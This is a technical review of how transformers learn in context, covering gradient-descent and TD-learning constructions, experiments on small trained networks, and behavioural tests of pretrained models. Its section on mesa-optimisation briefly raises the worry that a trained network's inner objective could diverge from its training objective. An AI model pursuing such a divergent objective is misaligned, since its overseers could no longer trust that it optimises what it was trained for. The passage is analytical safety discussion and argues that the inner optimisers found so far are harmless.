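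The results are weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues showed that $L$ linear attention layers with a certain pattern of zeros in their weights take exactly $L$ preconditioned steps. For two layers, they found the optimum only under extra restrictions on the weights. For more layers, they proved that some settings of this type are critical points, where the gradient of the training loss is zero. A critical point need not be the best solution, although the loss at these points was close to zero in their experiments with three layers.

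### Faster than gradient descent

Gradient descent can solve the doubling problem in one step with the right step size. The average squared input is $(1+4)/2 = 2.5$, so a step size of $1/2.5 = 0.4$ moves the weight from 0 to 2. Newton's method generalises this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix, which for regression is the average of $x_ix_i^\top$ over the examples in the prompt. The best single layer found by Ahn and colleagues uses a fixed matrix that suits a typical prompt, whereas Newton's method needs the inverse for the current prompt.

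A network can compute that inverse with multiplications alone. To find $1/a$, start with a small guess $m$ and repeat

$$m \leftarrow m\,(2 - a m)$$

With $a = 2.5$ and a first guess of 0.2, this gives 0.3, then 0.375, then about 0.398, approaching 0.4. A similar rule inverts matrices. For each successive $m$, we can take a single gradient step from zero with $m$ as the step size. The resulting predictions for the test input 3 compare with those of ordinary gradient descent as follows.

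| Step | Gradient descent | Newton-like iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while the Newton-like iteration squares the relative error, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/16 to 1/256. Fu and colleagues (2023) and Giannou and colleagues (2024) showed how to construct transformers whose layers carry out Newton-like methods.

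An intermediate option, which von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, needs no inverse. Each layer takes a gradient step and also replaces every input $x$ by $(I - \gamma XX^\top)x$, where the columns of $X$ are now the inputs and $\gamma$ is a small number. This shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most, so a single step size suits all directions better in the next layer. Ahn and colleagues proved that a more general version of GD++ is a critical point of the training loss for networks of any depth.

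"Gradient descent in the forward pass" covers a family of procedures. Even for linear regression, a network with more than one layer can implement better ones than plain gradient descent, and a trained network may well do so.

### Context as a change of weights

The proofs described so far depend on carefully chosen weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for almost any weights, a context has the same effect on a transformer block as a small change to the block's feed-forward weights. A transformer block here is an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network.

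The derivation takes a few lines. Let $f$ be the vector that attention passes to the feed-forward network when the input is a single token without context, and let $g$ be the vector it passes on for the same token with the context. The feed-forward network begins by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$. The aim is a change $\Delta W$ for which the altered matrix gives the same result without context as the original gives with it:

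$$(W + \Delta W)\,f = W g$$

Subtracting $Wf$ from both sides leaves $\Delta W f = W(g-f)$. One solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(g-f)\,f^\top}{\lVert f\rVert^2}$$

because $f^\top f = \lVert f \rVert^2$ cancels the denominator. Everything after the first multiplication then receives the same numbers, so the block's output is identical. The only condition is that $f$ isn't zero. The change is a column times a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix, and Dherin and colleagues proved that it is the smallest change that satisfies the equation. It has no effect on inputs at right angles to $f$.

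For example, let $W$ be the $2\times 2$ identity matrix, and suppose the context moves the vector from $f = (1,0)$ to $g = (1,2)$. The formula then gives a $\Delta W$ with a 2 in the lower left corner and zeros elsewhere, and $W + \Delta W$ turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,2)$.

Real blocks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, and layer normalisation, which rescales vectors. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the identity to blocks with both, and to every position in the text and every block in the network. The skip connection carries part of the context's effect past $W$, so the identity also requires a change to the block's final bias, a vector added at the end. In a five-layer transformer trained on regression problems, predictions computed from the formula matched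 the transformer's own.

For any nonzero vector $f$ and any vector $g$, some matrix turns $f$ into $g$. The identity therefore holds even for a network with random weights or a prompt of random words, as Dherin and colleagues point out. In those cases the context still "changes the weights", but nothing improves, so the identity does not show that a prompt fine-tunes the model. The change also differs from one token to the next, because it depends on $f$ and $g$, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all later inputs. $\Delta W$ is only a way of describing the output, and the model never computes it during a forward pass.

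The same caution applies to a second result in the paper. Dherin and colleagues showed that if the context arrives one token at a time, the equivalent weights go through a sequence $W_0, W_1, W_2, \dots$ that has the form of gradient descent. But any sequence of matrices has that form, even a random walk. If the step from $W_i$ to $W_{i+1}$ is $G_i$, it is a gradient step of size $h$ on the loss $-\text{trace}(G_i^\top W)/h$, which someone can write down only after seeing the step. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the content of their result is that each step measures how much one more token changes the output of attention.

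This identity describes learning only if the change reduces the error on a task. Dherin and colleagues showed that it does for linear attention, with weights chosen the way von Oswald and colleagues chose them. The implied change then equals one step of gradient descent on the squared error over all the examples in the prompt. The change is useful because of the choice of weights, which a real model would have to learn in training.

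### Reinforcement learning in the forward pass

In regression, each example comes with the right answer, but in reinforcement learning a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. One basic reinforcement learning task, policy evaluation, is to estimate the value of each state for an agent with a fixed policy. A state's value is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ below one for every step of delay.

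Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a transformer can do this by temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard algorithm from the 1980s. Let $\phi_j$ be a vector describing the $j$-th state that the agent visited and $R_{j+1}$ the reward that followed. Each token holds $\phi_j$, $\gamma\phi_{j+1}$ and $R_{j+1}$, so it describes one move. With the right weights, $L$ layers of linear attention perform $L$ updates of the form

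$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\big(R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w^\top\phi_{j+1} - w^\top\phi_j\big)\,\phi_j$$

where $w^\top\phi$ is the estimated value of a state, $n$ is the number of moves and $\alpha$ is the step size. This resembles the regression step, except that the missing right answer has a stand-in. The update compares the current estimate for a state with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

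Suppose an agent walks from room A to room B without reward, then leaves B and receives a reward of 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$. All value estimates start at zero, and the step size is large enough for each layer to correct its errors in full. The first layer raises the value of B to 1 but leaves A at 0, because it updates A using B's old estimate of 0. The second layer uses B's new estimate and raises A to 0.9. Both values are now correct, and the effect of the reward has moved back one room per layer.

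The target in TD learning contains the model's own estimate for the next state. The update treats that estimate as fixed even though it depends on $w$, so TD learning isn't gradient descent. Taking the full gradient gives the residual gradient method instead. Wang and colleagues showed that a transformer can run this method too, after a change to two blocks of one weight matrix. With other modifications, it can run TD($\lambda$), which passes credit back over several steps at once, or a version of TD that estimates average reward per step.

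The training in these papers rewards good value estimates without prescribing how to reach them. The theory here is less complete than for regression. For a single layer, Wang and colleagues proved that a small family of weights, including some that implement TD learning, is an invariant set, meaning that the average training update keeps the weights in this family once they are in it. They didn't prove that training reaches this family. In a follow-up, *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) proved that the TD weights are among the global minimisers of the training loss for multi-layer networks, and that the error of the estimates approaches zero as the number of layers grows. In their simplified setting, the prompt lists every state with the exact probabilities of what follows it, which a real agent wouldn't know.

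Lin and colleagues had earlier constructed transformers that run well-known exploration algorithms such as Thompson sampling. In the follow-up, Wang, Chandra and Zhang object that this construction is very complicated and that nobody has shown that training can produce it.

Three papers from May 2026 relax other assumptions.

- **Softmax attention.** Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, kept the softmax that real transformers use. The layers then run a new variant of TD learning, in which each state also learns from moves that began in similar states. Their proof that the estimates converge requires every state to give most of its attention to itself. With a discount factor of 0.9 the required share is above 95%.
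- **Better actions.** Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, moved from judging a policy to improving it. One linear attention block reads a record of recent behaviour along with the current parameters of the policy, and outputs improved parameters according to SARSA or actor-critic, two standard algorithms. A program outside the network then uses the new parameters to act and feeds the results back in. Liang and Lai also proved that training converges to the right weights, on condition that it starts close enough to them and that its targets are the updates of the algorithm itself.
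- **Chain of thought.** Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, used a single layer that writes out its current estimate of $w$, reads it back and improves it. Each round is one TD update, so a longer chain of thought can take the place of more layers. The error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor, and the length of the recorded experience sets that floor.

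None of these proofs involves a language model. The states, rewards and parameters are supplied as neatly arranged numbers, and the "thoughts" in the chain-of-thought construction are vectors rather than words.

### What a possibility proof can establish

These results prove that a network can run a real learning algorithm without changing its weights, and that it doesn't need an exotic design to do so. Earlier theorems showed that transformers can in principle compute almost anything, but as Akyürek and colleagues note, those theorems tend to require extreme numerical precision, enormous depth or an external memory. The constructions here use one attention layer per gradient step, which is well within the size of existing models.

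These proofs are poor evidence about what any particular model does. Transformers can run plain gradient descent, GD++, ridge regression, Lasso, Newton-like methods, TD learning and the residual gradient method, so proving that a transformer can run one of them doesn't show which one a given model uses. Akyürek and colleagues say their bounds cover what is enough to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. The optimality theorems narrow the choice, but only for models trained entirely on regression or value-estimation problems, so they don't answer Shen and colleagues' objection about real language models.

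A construction gives experimenters something definite to look for in a trained network. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the output of their layer depends only on two matrix products, one of $P$ and $W_V$ and the other of $W_K$ and $W_Q$. Multiplying one product by a number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Two networks can therefore have different weights and run the same algorithm, so experimenters have to correct for this rescaling before comparing a trained network with the construction.

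## Small transformers trained from scratch

Training might never find the weights that the proofs rely on. To see what it does find, researchers train small transformers on artificial problems for which they can calculate the best possible answer. Much of this work follows the experimental design introduced in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022).

A program picks a random function $f$ and some random inputs, and writes the inputs and outputs as a sequence $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots$ The transformer predicts each output from the current input and the pairs before it, and training reduces the squared error of those predictions. Each sequence uses a new function, so memorising individual functions helps little. After training, the experimenters fix the weights and test the transformer on new functions.

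The first functions were linear, $f(x) = w^\top x$, where $x$ was a list of 20 random numbers and $w$ a list of 20 random weights. The network used the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and was trained on 32 million functions. Garg and colleagues scaled the error so that always answering zero would give an error of 1. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear model, can recover 20 unknown weights exactly from 20 noiseless examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

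Memorization can't explain this. Even if the network had stored all 32 million weight vectors and picked the best match for each prompt, its error would have been about 0.2. Another network, trained on only 10,000 weight vectors, did nearly as well, although picking the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.5.

Garg and colleagues then changed the prompts. In one test, each coordinate had the same sign in all the examples, but the test input's signs could differ, so it usually lay far from every example. The error after 40 examples rose only to 0.004, whereas a method that copies the answers of similar examples would have done much worse. Tripling the size of all the inputs raised the error to 0.58. A single layer of linear attention with a fixed step size has the same weakness.

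They also trained a separate transformer for each of three harder families of functions, again with 20 inputs.

| Functions | Examples | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, only 3 weights not zero | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision trees with four levels of branching | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost, which combines many trees) |
| Two-layer neural networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (the same kind of network, trained on the examples) |

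The comparison on decision trees overstates the transformer's advantage over XGBoost. All the trees in the experiment branched on whether a coordinate was positive, and the transformer had trained on many of them, while XGBoost started without that information. When Garg and colleagues gave XGBoost only the signs of the coordinates, its error fell by half, to 0.31.

The transformer trained on small neural networks could also learn linear functions, although it had not been trained on them. It learned them about as fast as a neural network trained by gradient descent, with an error of 0.05 after 50 examples, whereas least squares reaches zero error after only 20. The family of functions used in training therefore affects how a transformer learns as well as what it can learn.

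Garg and colleagues began training on inputs in which only five coordinates varied, then gradually added the others. Without this curriculum, the loss stayed flat for a long time before dropping sharply, and with 50-coordinate inputs it barely changed in 500,000 training steps.

### Which algorithm the trained network resembles

Many methods give the same answer once there are enough noiseless examples, so Akyürek and colleagues looked at prompts with too few to determine the weights. Suppose the only example is the input $(1,1)$ with the answer 2. The weights $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$ all fit it, and least squares by convention gives the smallest, $(1,1)$. A 16-layer transformer trained on inputs with eight entries behaved the same way. Its predictions stayed close to those of least squares for almost any number of examples, and were much further from those of nearest-neighbour averages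 or a single step of gradient descent.

When the answers are noisy, the best predictor is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of the true weights. Akyürek and colleagues found that this penalty also best matched the transformer's predictions at every noise level they tried.

The algorithm a transformer most resembled also depended on its depth. On noiseless data, a one-layer transformer came closest to a single gradient step, though the match was poor. Transformers with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more came closest to least squares.

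Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes, small networks that predict a particular quantity from another network's activations. On problems with four inputs, a probe could recover $X^\top y$, the sum of each input multiplied by its answer, from about layer 7, and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. Both gradient descent and ridge regression use $X^\top y$ to find the weights, so this order fits either. A probe can also recover a quantity that the network doesn't use.

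Von Oswald and colleagues compared trained weights with weights they had constructed to perform gradient descent. They trained one layer of linear attention on problems with ten input variables and ten examples, with each example's input and answer in the same token. After they corrected for scale, the two sets of weights matched so well that averaging them left the loss unchanged. When inputs were larger than in training, the trained layer's errors also grew as quickly as those of gradient descent.

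Deeper linear networks did better than as many plain gradient steps as they had layers. Their predictions almost perfectly matched those of GD++, the variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each layer. In a five-layer network, however, averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones no longer worked, so the evidence for the mechanism is weaker there. The match was also looser in networks with softmax attention and layer normalisation.

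Von Oswald and colleagues also tested inputs and answers in separate tokens, as in ordinary text. A two-layer network then matched one step of gradient descent, not two. Just before its performance jumped to that level, the first layer's output became highly sensitive to the neighbouring token. They concluded that the first layer copies each answer into its input's token, leaving only the second layer to carry out a gradient step.

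Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that gradient descent is the wrong model for deeper networks. They trained a 12-layer transformer of Garg's design, then retrained only its final read-out step, once for each layer, to get a prediction from every depth. This let them compare successive layers with successive steps of known algorithms. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method, and some layers made as much as hundreds of steps of gradient descent.

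Fu and colleagues then gave the inputs 100 times more variance in half of the directions. They chose new directions for every prompt, so that no fixed correction stored in the weights could help. Gradient descent now needed about 2,000 steps. The transformer did as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as before.

This doesn't prove that the network runs Newton's method, and Fu and colleagues don't claim that it does. The layers also progress at a similar rate to BFGS, another algorithm that uses curvature. Fu and colleagues' construction performs one Newton iteration per layer and needs eight more layers for setup and read-out, so with 12 layers it would perform four iterations. The trained network must reach 21 some other way. Fu and colleagues also mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024), who found that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method by approximating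 the inverse implicitly. Both sides found that deep networks correct for curvature and that plain gradient descent is too slow to explain the results, so their views are closer than their papers' titles suggest.

The architecture matters as well. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on the same problems. Its errors were much larger than the transformer's, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones, much like an algorithm that takes a single gradient step on each example.

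### From regression problems to sequence prediction

The experimenters trained and tested each of these networks on the same format, which was part of Shen and colleagues' objection to the gradient-descent account. Text seldom consists of clean input-answer pairs from one family of functions, so training on it may produce different algorithms. Garg and colleagues left open how far large language models learn the way these networks do.

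Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to ordinary pretraining. Their transformers predicted the next item in a sequence of vectors, and in the simplest case each vector depended linearly on the one before:

$$s_{t+1} = W s_t + \text{noise}$$

Each sequence used a new random matrix $W$, so a network had to estimate it from the vectors it had seen so far. Every neighbouring pair of vectors can serve as an example, with $s_t$ as the input and $s_{t+1}$ as the answer, even though the sequence doesn't mark any pair as one.

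One layer of linear attention again learned a single gradient step almost exactly, provided that each token already contained two neighbouring vectors. Standard seven-layer transformers received one vector per token, and their first layer learned to pair neighbouring vectors. Probes could predict the next vector more accurately at each later layer. As the sequence grew longer, the transformers' error fell almost exactly as it does for an algorithm that first corrects for curvature, one step per layer, and then takes a gradient step. This agreement is more convincing because von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the algorithm for its own best performance, not to imitate the transformer.

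When the sequences followed nonlinear rules, the early feed-forward layers computed useful features and later layers fitted a linear model to those features. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) gives constructions of transformers that work this way and reports that trained transformers contain several of these mechanisms.

Von Oswald and colleagues then gave the networks regression problems, which had not been part of training, in the form $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$. The error rose briefly, similar to a rise seen in language models, then fell as examples accumulated. They traced one cause of the rise to the first layer, which pairs every item with the next. The network therefore fits not only the intended rule from $x_1$ to $y_1$ but also one from $y_1$ to $x_2$, which are unrelated. Inserting a specially trained token between examples reduced the error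 considerably.

This is in-context learning of a task format that the model wasn't trained for, although the setting is still far from language. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that their sequences consist of continuous values and lack the deep hierarchical structure of text.

Neighbouring items in real sequences also tend to resemble each other, whereas the examples in Garg's prompts are independent. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, calculated what difference this makes to a simplified linear attention model. If $\ell$ examples are correlated with each other but not with the test input, they are worth only

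$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

independent examples. Here $\rho$ is the variance of the noise, and $k_2$ is 1 for independent examples and larger for correlated ones. Suppose each example has a correlation of 0.5 with each of its two neighbours and none with the rest, which makes $k_2$ about 1.5. With a noise variance of 0.5, 100 such examples are worth 75 independent ones. The formula assumes that correlations fade over a distance much shorter than the prompt.

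Correlation between the test input and the examples, by contrast, lowers the error. Letey and colleagues found that this benefit was modest with linear attention and much larger with softmax attention. Theories based on linear attention therefore leave out part of what real transformers can do with a sequence.

### An optimiser inside the network

Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term mesa-optimisation in 2019, distinguish two objectives. The base objective is what training optimises, such as low prediction error, and the mesa-objective is whatever the trained network itself optimises. AI safety researchers worry that the two could differ, because training selects a network for its outputs and doesn't set its mesa-objective directly.

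In the sequence experiments, von Oswald and colleagues could write the mesa-objective down:

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

where $\Phi$ is a temporary linear model that exists only in the activations. The network fits $\Phi$ to the vectors that have already appeared and uses it to predict the next one.

Minimizing $L_t$ is very different from having goals in the world. A system that pursues a goal has to choose actions according to what they would bring about, and nothing in $L_t$ refers to the consequences of the network's output. Finding gradient descent on a regression loss inside a transformer is therefore no evidence that the transformer has goals. A system could also pursue goals without using gradient descent internally.

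The experiments support the narrower claim that ordinary training can produce an inner optimiser that nobody designed. In the regression test, the network kept fitting every neighbouring pair when only half of the pairs were meaningful, which is a harmless example of a mesa-objective that no longer suits the task.

### Learner or lookup table

Garg's main experiment had an unlimited supply of new functions. Any real dataset contains a finite number of tasks, and the best predictor for a finite list of tasks gives no weight to any other task. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether transformers have the same limitation. They trained networks on regression problems with eight inputs and up to 16 noisy examples, and drew the true weights for each problem from a fixed list of $M$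 vectors.

They compared each network with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor averages the vectors on the list, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which is optimal when the true weight vector is drawn from a normal distribution.

The memorising predictor and ridge regression can give very different predictions, even with one input variable. Suppose the list contains only the weights $-1$ and $1$, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt contains the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$. The memorising predictor assigns nearly all its probability to the weight 1, which fits the examples poorly but better than $-1$ does, and predicts 3 for the input 3. Ridge regression estimates a weight of $10/5.25 \approx 1.90$ and predicts 5.71, close to the true answer of 6.

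With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they moved towards ridge regression, and they did so with far fewer tasks than the memorising predictor itself needed. The turning point came between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. More training data from the same tasks made the networks more like the memorising predictor below that point and more like ridge regression above it.

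Above the threshold, a network does slightly worse on its training tasks than the memorising predictor. It can learn new tasks because it falls short of the optimum for its training data. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the pretraining tasks can't fully explain in-context learning. The network still behaves much like a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers all weight vectors instead of only those on the list. The new tasks were also linear problems, with weights drawn from the same normal distribution as those on the list, so they were new only in a limited sense.

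Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold considerably. More layers or wider vectors raised it, so a larger network needs more varied data before it stops memorising, all else being equal. For a smaller network, the threshold was about $2^{11.5}$, or 2,900 tasks.

In-context learning depends on how the training data is distributed, as well as on the number of tasks. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues studied transformers that learned to label images. A network could get the label from its weights, if it had memorised the class, or from a labelled example earlier in the sequence. In-context learning emerged when the data had many rare classes and a class that appeared once in a sequence was likely to appear again soon. Rare classes are hard to memorise, and the repetition makes earlier examples useful for labelling later ones. Ordinary text has both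 properties. For example, an unusual surname may appear many times in one article and almost nowhere else.

Also in 2022, Louis Kirsch and colleagues reported that whether a network memorises, generalises or fails to learn at all depends on the number of tasks and the size of the model, with abrupt changes between these outcomes.

### When in-context learning fades

A network can also lose in-context learning as training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used data for which either the context or memorised knowledge was enough to give the right answer. In-context learning appeared first, then disappeared as the networks came to rely on their weights. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal the change. They saw this across a range of model sizes and datasets, and suggest that it matters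 for developers who train small models for a very long time to make them cheap to run.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer one explanation for both the threshold and the later loss. They trained transformers on three kinds of problem: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression, and classification. For each, they defined a memorising predictor $M$ and a generalising predictor $G$. The networks behaved like $M$ when trained on few tasks and like $G$ when trained on many. With an intermediate number, they began close to $G$ and later switched to $M$.

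Wurgaft and colleagues describe a network's output as a weighted average of the two:

$$\text{output} \approx p\,M + (1-p)\,G$$

The weight $p$ behaves like the probability of a hypothesis. It rises with the evidence that $M$ fits the training data better than $G$, and falls with the extra complexity of $M$, which has to represent every task separately. Early in training there is little evidence, so the simpler $G$ dominates even though it fits less well. As training continues, the better fit of $M$ can outweigh its complexity.

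An example with invented numbers shows how the number of tasks affects the time until the switch. Suppose that each stored task adds one unit of complexity, and that with $D$ tasks the better fit of $M$ offsets $1/D$ units per training step. With 100 tasks, $M$ has to offset 100 units at 0.01 per step, which takes 10,000 steps. With 200 tasks, it has to offset 200 units at 0.005 per step, which takes 40,000 steps. Wurgaft and colleagues found a broadly similar trend in trained networks, where the time until the switch grows faster than the number of tasks.

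With enough tasks, the switch would come after any practical training run had ended, which would look like a threshold. It is less clear that the switch would always come. Raventós and colleagues extended the training of their small network from 500,000 to 2 million steps. When trained on more than about 2,900 tasks, it still learned much like a network trained on an unlimited supply of tasks.

The formula for $p$ has three adjustable numbers. After Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them, the formula predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions they hadn't used for the fit, and without access to the weights. The method requires exact versions of both predictors, which are available for urns and straight lines but not for the tasks in a large collection of text.

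## Behavioural tests of pretrained language models

Researchers have no exact predictors for ordinary text, so they test pretrained language models with less direct comparisons. They compare a prompted model with a fine-tuned copy, or change the prompt in a way that should affect one kind of learner but not another.

### In-context learning as implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that a GPT model in effect fine-tunes itself by gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Their derivation drops the softmax and regroups the attention sum as described earlier, so that the examples act as a change to the layer's weights. Because a gradient step has the same form as this change, they called the value vectors of the example tokens "meta-gradients".

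Like the identity of Dherin and colleagues, this holds for any weights, so it isn't by itself evidence of learning. Dai and colleagues also don't say what function the meta-gradient is a gradient of, a question Blaine raised in a 2023 forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*.

Dai and colleagues also compared prompting with real fine-tuning. They tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks such as judging film reviews and sorting news by topic. They either put up to 32 labelled examples in the prompt or trained the model on the same examples and then gave it the test question alone. To keep the two conditions similar, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices and took one gradient step per example, in the order of the prompt.

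| Measure, averaged over six tasks | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | none given |
| Cosine between the two changes to attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between attention weights within the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
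| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, so these scores indicate only partial similarity. The accuracy figures differ more. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model got 70.5% right without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt. Part of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting may come from the choice of examples, since Dai and colleagues tried several random draws and kept the one that worked best in the prompt.

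The overlap in correct answers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a method that gets 92.7% of the reviews right will probably get most of the same reviews right as a less accurate method, even if the two methods are unrelated.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found problems with the measures. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every attention output to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples. Deutch and colleagues showed that this can make unrelated changes look similar. For example, if two unrelated random changes, each of length $\sqrt{3}$, are added separately to an output of length 1, the cosine between the changes is 0, but after the rescaling it is 1/4, which is higher than either of Dai's averages.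 When Deutch and colleagues left out the rescaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

Deutch and colleagues then ran the same test on networks with random weights, which can't learn in context. Averaged over five datasets, the similarity of attention outputs was about 0.09 for both the trained and untrained models, so pretraining didn't produce this similarity. The result for attention weights is less damaging to Dai's claim. When they compared the changes in attention weights instead of the weights themselves, the similarity averaged 0.22 for the trained model and 0.15 for the untrained one, though most of that difference came from a single dataset.

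Blaine had suggested a simpler reason for the similarity scores. Prompting and fine-tuning both improve the model's answers, and changes that improve answers may resemble each other more than they resemble noise, whatever the mechanism. The untrained networks show that similar scores can occur even without this improvement.

Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural difference between the two procedures, which they call layer causality. In a forward pass, each layer receives information only from the layers below it. A forward pass therefore can't directly imitate ordinary fine-tuning, which updates each layer using a gradient that carries information back from all the layers above.

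Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent without this problem. Each layer predicts the next token through the model's final read-out step and is updated using only the error of that prediction. This raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167, and that of changes in attention weights from 0.267 to 0.336. The procedure matches in-context learning better than ordinary fine-tuning does, but the scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues acknowledge that the increase may have irrelevant causes.

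### Sparse weights and reordered examples

Shen and colleagues separated two hypotheses behind the slogan "in-context learning is gradient descent". The first is that, for a given task, there are some transformer weights that make the two equivalent. The constructions described earlier support this. The second, which is much stronger, is that the two are equivalent for any transformer pretrained on natural data and any well-defined task. They tested the second hypothesis on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta.

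Shen and colleagues first examined the weights. At LLaMA's size, von Oswald's one-layer construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and about 75% of those in the value matrix. LLaMA's matrices had far fewer zeros, even when they counted very small weights as zeros.

Counting zeros is a poor test, however, because the count depends on the coordinates in which the network happens to store its information. The matrix

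$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

keeps the first coordinate of a vector and discards the second. Rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees and the same operation becomes a matrix with 1/2 in every position. A trained model has no reason to prefer the first version, so dense weights don't exclude the algorithm. Shen and colleagues' other point about the construction is harder to answer. Its projection matrix contains the factor $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples, and fixed weights can't adjust that factor to each prompt.

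Shen and colleagues' main argument against equating in-context learning with gradient descent is that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples. Full-batch gradient descent averages the error over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, the output probabilities varied considerably. They would not have varied at all if in-context learning were equivalent to full-batch gradient descent, whether on the whole model or on some smaller model inside it.

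This excludes the full-batch version but not every version. Most language models are causal, meaning that each token can attend only to earlier ones. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, worked out what this restriction does to von Oswald's construction. The token of the first example never receives any information about the second, so the layers can't fit one model to all the examples together. Each position instead has its own estimate of the weights. With enough layers, the estimates satisfy

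$$w_{j+1} = w_j + \frac{(y_{j+1} - w_j x_{j+1})\,x_{j+1}^\top}{\lVert x_{j+1}\rVert^2}$$

This is online gradient descent, which takes one step per example, large enough to fit that example exactly. Suppose two noisy examples have the same input, 1, and the answers 2 and 4. The rule ends with a weight of 4 in that order and 2 in the reverse order, while least squares gives 3 either way. Since the steps never get smaller, the estimate may not settle on the best answer even with unlimited examples.

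So a causal model can run a form of gradient descent and still be sensitive to order. Dai's comparison had already used an order-dependent version, with one step per example. Shen and colleagues partly anticipated this reply by also measuring two order-dependent optimisers, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. They found that LLaMA's in-context learning was much more sensitive to order than either. But neither optimiser follows Ding's rule, in which the latest example can override all the earlier ones.

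Sensitivity to the order of examples may reflect the attention mask more than the learning algorithm. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, compared causal models with prefix models, whose tokens can attend to the whole prompt in both directions. They gave each model ten examples in 20 orders and took a majority vote over its answers. Of the film-review questions that the causal model Llama2-chat-13B got right by majority vote, it answered 58.4% wrongly in at least one order. For the prefix model Flan-T5-XXL, the figure was 6.7%. The models also differ in their training, so the mask may not be the only cause.

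Ding and colleagues pretrained pairs of T5 models that differed only in the attention mask, then fine-tuned them in the same way. With five examples in the prompt, the largest prefix model scored 39.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the largest causal model scored 30.5%. This fits their theory, although seeing the whole prompt could help a model for reasons unrelated to gradient descent.

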